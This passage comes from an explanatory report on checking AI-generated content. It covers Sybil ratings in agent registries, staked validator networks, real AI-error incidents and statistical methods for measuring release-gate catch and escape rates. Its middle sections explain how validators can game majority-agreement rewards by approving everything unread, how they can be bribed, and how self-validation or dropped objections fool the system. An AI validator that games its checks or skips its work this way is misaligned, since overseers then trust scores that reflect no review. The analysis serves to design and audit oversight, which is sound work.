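There are no main-network validations to study, so the best evidence of how people behave in this system comes from its ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from the end of January to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one party uses many accounts to pose as independent reviewers.

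| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers inferred the flags from patterns in the data, so a flag does not prove misconduct, and the 59.2% of reviewers flagged on BNB Smart Chain were only 45 accounts. On Ethereum, most reviewers were flagged, but most rated agents still had some valid ratings left. On Base, however, an airline that chose an agent by its rating would usually have been relying on suspect reviews. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of payment systems for AI agents, cites a second study that also found many registrations but little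 real activity, and reports that the richer evidence came from a small group of agents.

Faking a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The ratings also had almost no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

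The Validation Registry is better protected against that attack. Its scores must be between 0 and 100, so one score of 0 would lower the same average by less than 0.1. Only the validator named in the request can respond, so strangers can't post scores.

But new accounts are cheap, and that is still a problem. The Reputation Registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but coordinated accounts appeared anyway. The validation rules on Ethereum's site contain no similar ban, so the research company could open a second account, name it as the validator and give itself a score of 100. Even a ban would only stop it from using an account openly linked to the agent. The airline has to know who controls the validator's address, and that information has to come from outside the registry.

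### Networks of staked validators

A single validator can be bribed, hacked or careless. *ERC-8294*, an extension proposed by a group at Pocket Network, would let a whole network act as the named validator. The client could specify the number of validators, the minimum number of separate operators running them, a deadline and how to combine the verdicts. The network would post one result to the Validation Registry, with a link to the validators' signed responses.

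Those signatures prove who gave the included responses, but not that every response was included. Suppose seven validators examine the report, with three in favour and four against. If the rules require only five responses, whoever collects them could drop two objections and publish an approval by three votes to two. Pocket Network's collaborators acknowledge this gap. One remedy is to select the validators by a fixed formula, so that anyone can work out who should have responded. Another is for each validator to publish its own response before the network announces the result. Neither remedy helps if the separate operators use the same model and therefore make the same mistakes.

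Many networks also require a stake, a deposit that a validator can lose for bad work. AgentChain can take a deposit fairly because re-running one step shows who was wrong, so one honest challenger can defeat a dishonest worker without winning a vote. Re-running one step can't settle whether a report is misleading, so a network that judges content needs another test. An obvious one is to pay validators that agree with the majority and penalise those that don't.

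This rule can reward validators for not reading anything. In the earlier example, 5% of 10,000 replies are defective. If the majority is always right, a validator that reads every reply, catches 80% of defects and wrongly stops 10% of sound replies will agree with the majority 8,950 times. A validator that approves everything unread will agree 9,500 times, so it earns more money without doing any work. Larger rewards and penalties increase its advantage.

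If every validator learned to do this, they would always agree, none would lose its stake and all 500 defective replies would go out.

With base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate a, careful reading produces more agreement than automatic approval only if

b > a / (a + c).

In this example, more than 11.1% of replies would have to be defective. The network could reach that level by adding about 690 planted defects to every 10,000 real replies, and it would need more to cover the cost of reading. It would also need somebody trustworthy to plant the defects and keep the answers secret, which would bring back the central authority the network was meant to replace.

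The majority can also be wrong. If six of seven validators compare the report with the outdated fare page, they will approve it. The seventh might check the rival's current fares, find the error and lose money for reporting it. A validator that expects this will report what it thinks the others will say.

Stakes offer little protection against bribery under this rule. Suppose each of the seven validators has staked $500 and a seller bribes four of them to approve a false report. Those four are the majority, so they keep their stakes, and the three honest validators pay the penalty. The bribes can therefore total less than the $2,000 that the four have staked. They only have to be large enough to make each of the four confident that the others will go along.

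Rewarding validators for agreeing with each other can still work reasonably well when the truth is easy to find and they can't coordinate. If they are checking whether a quoted price appears on a given page, the simplest way to predict the others' answers is to read the page. The method is least reliable for hidden errors and disputed judgements, where an organisation has most reason to want a second opinion.

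### The case for a minimal registry

According to the specification, the standard's registries make signals public in a common format, and its designers expect other organisations to build rating systems on top. The specification also says security should be proportional to the value at risk, so a pizza order needs less checking than a medical diagnosis. The designers never promised that the registries would decide whom to trust, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* likewise argues that blockchain records are not meant to make trust unnecessary.

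This is a fair defence of leaving the scoring method open, because a registry that required one type of check would be useless for most content. A public log with signed receipts could preserve the score of 92 just as well, but ERC-8004 also lets a third party's escrow contract read the score and release payment without access to the research company's records.

The defence depends on somebody building the parts that are still missing. Xiong and colleagues found that there was not yet a system for rating reviewers, although the designers had expected one to emerge. Quicknode suggests that careful buyers will notice a validator that scores every agent between 95 and 100. They might, but a validator with honest and careful clients could give the same scores.

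The developer of the action-judging validator proposes a stronger test, in which validators publish their verdicts before the outcome is known and leave their failures public. This works for trades because market prices soon show which verdicts were right. But the airline may never learn that its report was wrong about international flights, in which case the score of 92 would remain on the validator's record as a success.

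## How often bad content passes, and how to measure it

Public reports of AI errors can show where a release gate failed, but not how often gates fail. To measure the failure rate, an organisation has to test its own gate with known defects and recheck some of what it has already released.

### Where the gates broke

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom errors in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a case from Ventures Media, which publishes *Elle*, *Marie Claire* and *Forbes* in Belgium. In June 2025, the broadcaster VRT found that more than half of Elle Belgium's articles that year carried the names of two journalists who did not seem to exist. An executive said that AI had written the articles entirely, as a test, and that no editor had reviewed them, so there was no approval gate. The articles now carry a notice saying that the editorial team reviewed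 and edited them. The team may have done so later, but readers can't tell without a record of when each review took place.

It is hard to say how many organisations work without a gate. *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers*, published by Dynamic Business, reports a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers. Among the professionals, 27% said their organisation shared AI-generated work without checking it first, as did 28% of the decision-makers. Figma, a design software company, commissioned the survey and used it to promote human craft, so it had an interest in the result. The figures cover work shared with colleagues as well as customers. They also count people who say it happens, not items that go out unchecked, so an organisation that skips one check in a thousand could look the same as one that never checks.

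In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued rulings that their staff had drafted with AI and that had bypassed the usual reviews. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) explained what had happened in letters to the director of the courts' administrative office. FedScoop quotes Wingate as saying that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. The version on the public docket was an early draft that had skipped them all. Neals also indicated that his draft was released before the routine reviews.

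Neals has since put his AI policy in writing, but a clerk can overlook a written policy as easily as a spoken one. A docketing system that rejected any ruling without a recorded approval would have stopped both drafts. The two cases can't be used to judge how well the judges' usual reviews work, because neither draft went through one.

In April 2026, *The New York Times* published a quotation in which the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, appeared to call politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to Tobitt's list, an AI tool had presented its summary of his views as his words. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The reporter was the first person who could have stopped the quotation. Any editor who read the article afterwards would have seen a plausible remark attributed to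 a particular speech. Software could have caught the error with a simple search of the speech for the quoted words.

### A check for broken links

A 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government was checked, but for the wrong defect. The government had hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 1 July, three days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers.

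The report also cited works that did not exist. One, a book supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, appeared in six footnotes. Those footnotes had no links, so a search for broken links could not find the problem. An outside researcher, named as Rudge in Fortune (2025), identified the errors after publication.

Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, the firm's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", and Deloitte (2025) apologised. By the second account, staff had bypassed at least part of the review. Both accounts could be true if staff did a quicker review than the firm's rules required.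 A firm whose reviewers miss errors needs better reviewing, while a firm whose staff skip reviews needs software that enforces them.

The client's controls also had not prevented this use of AI. In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) said it had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

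After the errors became public, officials checked each of the report's roughly 140 references and marked about a third for review. Many of the faults were small, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. The officials also missed some faults. The report cited the same Ombudsman's report five times with the wrong number, and they flagged three of those citations but marked the other two accurate.

Deloitte then carried out what it called an independent review, under its own chief risk officer, and issued a corrected version on 26 September. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that this version contained new citation errors, and that two academics doubted whether the work it now cited was relevant. Deloitte had, for example, proposed replacing an invented article on social security by Carolyn Adams with a real article of hers on the structure of the information commissioner's office.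 A reviewer who checked only whether each source existed would have approved the replacement. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another round of corrections on 3 February 2026 but doesn't describe them.

### Testing a chatbot's answers about voting

Testing a system directly gives an actual error rate, but the tester has to use the same version as the public. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot thousands of questions about voting through its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model, and 33% of the answers are wrong. The company might reasonably object that some of its safeguards work only on the public website, so the test couldn't measure their effect.

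The tester could measure the safeguards' effect by sending the same questions to the same model through the website. If 30% of those answers were wrong, the safeguards would have removed only about a tenth of the errors.

An error rate also depends on which questions the tester asks and what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six leading models on questions about US elections, partly on whether their answers were complete. An answer that gave the correct polling hours but left out the registration deadline might score poorly there and still pass a test that counted only wrong or outdated statements.

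### Why incident lists can't give a catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, an organisation needs to know how many defects reached the gate and how many the gate stopped. An incident list contains only some of the defects that got through. Suppose two newspapers each publish one invented quotation in a year, and each has one entry on Tobitt's list as a result. If one had stopped 99 other invented quotations and the other had stopped none, their catch rates would be 99% and 0%.

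The public occasionally learns about bad content that reviewers caught before release. The Toronto magazine *The Grind* delayed an issue in June 2025 after its editors concluded that AI had probably written several articles they had commissioned. But an airline that stops a false refund promise from reaching a customer has no reason to announce it.

The list of escapes is incomplete too. *Business Insider* removed two essays by a contributor with a false identity, then searched its other output and removed 36 more because of doubts about who had written them or whether they were true. Without that search, those 36 would probably still look like successful approvals. Three months after publication, *Science* removed an article by someone impersonating a freelance journalist, apparently with the help of AI. Its editors found out only because they saw the real journalist's warnings online.

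Court filings are a better-documented case, because opposing lawyers and judges have reasons to look up citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, usually fake citations. The list had about 712 decisions by late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill AI, 2026).

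The number tripled in less than ten months. More lawyers may have used AI, or judges may have become better at spotting fake citations and more willing to write about them, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers became more careless. Charlotin warns, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not cover all fake citations.

Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, either. The 2,184 on the list would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, or about 0.02% of 10 million. Neither percentage would be a catch rate, because the list leaves out every fake citation that a lawyer removed before filing.

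Incident lists are still useful for learning what kinds of defect to test for. An organisation that reads the Deloitte emails, for example, would know to test its gate with invented books as well as broken links.

### Planting defects in a working gate

Planted errors, described earlier as a test of reviewers, can also test the whole gate, including the automated check. Suppose the airline plants 100 defective replies among its normal ones. The automated check flags 80, and reviewers stop 40 of those. The gate's catch rate is 40%, and the airline can see that 20 defects got past the automated check and 40 got past the reviewers.

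With only 100 planted defects, chance has a large effect on the result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%. With 400 planted defects and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 45%. The airline would need to plant many more defects to measure each kind separately.

The planted replies should enter at the start, look like ordinary drafts and come from someone who doesn't run the gate. They should include different kinds of defect in realistic proportions. If the airline plants only wrong prices, its rule check might catch them all, and the airline would not learn whether the gate detects a missing death certificate. A separate list of planted texts lets the publishing software block any that the gate approves.

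Even carefully planted defects may be easier to catch than real ones, because the person planting them can only think of certain mistakes and may make them more obvious than the generator's. The laboratory catch rates described earlier have the same weakness, so the airline should also look for real defects among the replies it has released.

### Rechecking a random sample

To estimate the escape rate, experts recheck a random sample of released replies, preferably without seeing the validator's scores.

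Suppose they check 300 replies and find no defects. If the escape rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen replies are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At an escape rate of 1%, the probability of finding no defects in 300 replies is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make a clean sample less likely. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence that its escape rate is below about 1%. For any large sample with no defects, dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

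If the experts do find defects, the upper limit rises.

| Defects found in 300 | Observed escape rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The airline must choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps checking until the result looks good, or replaces a sample that contained a defect, these limits no longer apply.

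They also assume that the experts notice every defect. If experts catch only a share s of the defects, the limit for a clean sample becomes about 3 / (n × s). The Australian officials flagged the wrong report number in three of five places, or 60%. An expert with that catch rate who found nothing in 300 replies could claim only that the defect rate is below about 1.7%. Having two experts work separately and compare their findings would help, provided they don't tend to miss the same defects.

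A clean sample can also miss a serious problem with one topic. If 2% of the airline's replies concern bereavement fares, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are sound, the escape rate on that topic could be as high as 39%, at the same level of confidence. The airline could draw a separate random sample of, say, 100 replies about bereavement fares. When it calculates the overall rate, it must weight each topic by its share of released replies, or the extra sample will distort the result.

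Random sampling can also give the catch rate for real defects. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the gate stopped 200 defective replies and released 9,800, of which 300 were defective. The airline doesn't know about the 300. If experts find nine defects in a random sample of 300 released replies, the estimated escape rate is 3%, which implies about 294 defects among the 9,800. The estimated catch rate is then

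200 / (200 + 294) = 40%.

This matches the true figure, though the interval is wide, at roughly 27% to 60%. An 80% catch rate on the planted defects would almost certainly have meant they were too easy to catch.

### Rechecking only flagged items

If experts recheck only the replies that the automated check flagged, which contain the most defects, they will never see the defects it missed, and the check will appear to miss nothing. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this verification bias.

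In the same example, the automated check flagged 1,350 replies, of which 400 were defective. The 8,650 replies it did not flag included another 100 defective ones.

| Replies that experts recheck | Defects they find | Catch rate this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 80% |
| Only the 1,350 flagged | 400 flagged | 100% |
| All 1,350 flagged and a random 865 unflagged | 400 flagged, about 10 unflagged | About 80% |

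In the last row, the experts check a tenth of the unflagged replies, so each defect they find there counts as ten in the estimate. This corrects the bias and takes less than a quarter of the work of checking every reply. The estimate is still rough because it relies on only about ten such defects, but the airline could improve it by combining several months of samples.

Relying on customer complaints causes a similar bias. A passenger is likely to complain if an airline refuses her a promised refund, but if it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for a reduced fare, she may just pay full fare. An airline that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate the errors that cost customers money without their knowing it.

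### What operators have published

For release gates in everyday use, no operator or validation service appears to have published a catch rate (the share of planted defects the gate stops) or an escape rate (the share of a random sample of approved items that turn out to be defective). The closest figure to an escape rate comes from a regulator, not from the firms themselves. FINRA found that 10% of communications filed after use were noncompliant.

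A validation supplier often can't calculate these figures alone. It knows which scores it returned, but the customer sets the threshold, decides what to publish and receives the complaints. The customer could calculate the figures alone, but it has little to gain from publishing an unflattering result when its competitors publish nothing.

Statements after an incident usually leave out the numbers that would make them useful. The technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter in 2026 over AI-generated quotations and said it had reviewed recent work without finding further problems, but Tobitt's account doesn't give the number of articles the site reviewed. Finding no problems in 300 randomly chosen articles would be reassuring, but with only ten, an error rate of up to 26% would still be plausible.

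One complete recheck in Tobitt's list includes the total number of items checked. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC, found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 blog posts (28%) by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who had used AI to summarise reports. The percentage is far more informative than the count alone, although it covers only one writer's blog.

The airline could report its own results just as briefly. It might say that experts rechecked a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 replies it released in November and found nine with a false or missing condition. It could add that its gate stopped 40 of 100 planted defects, and list how many there were of each kind.
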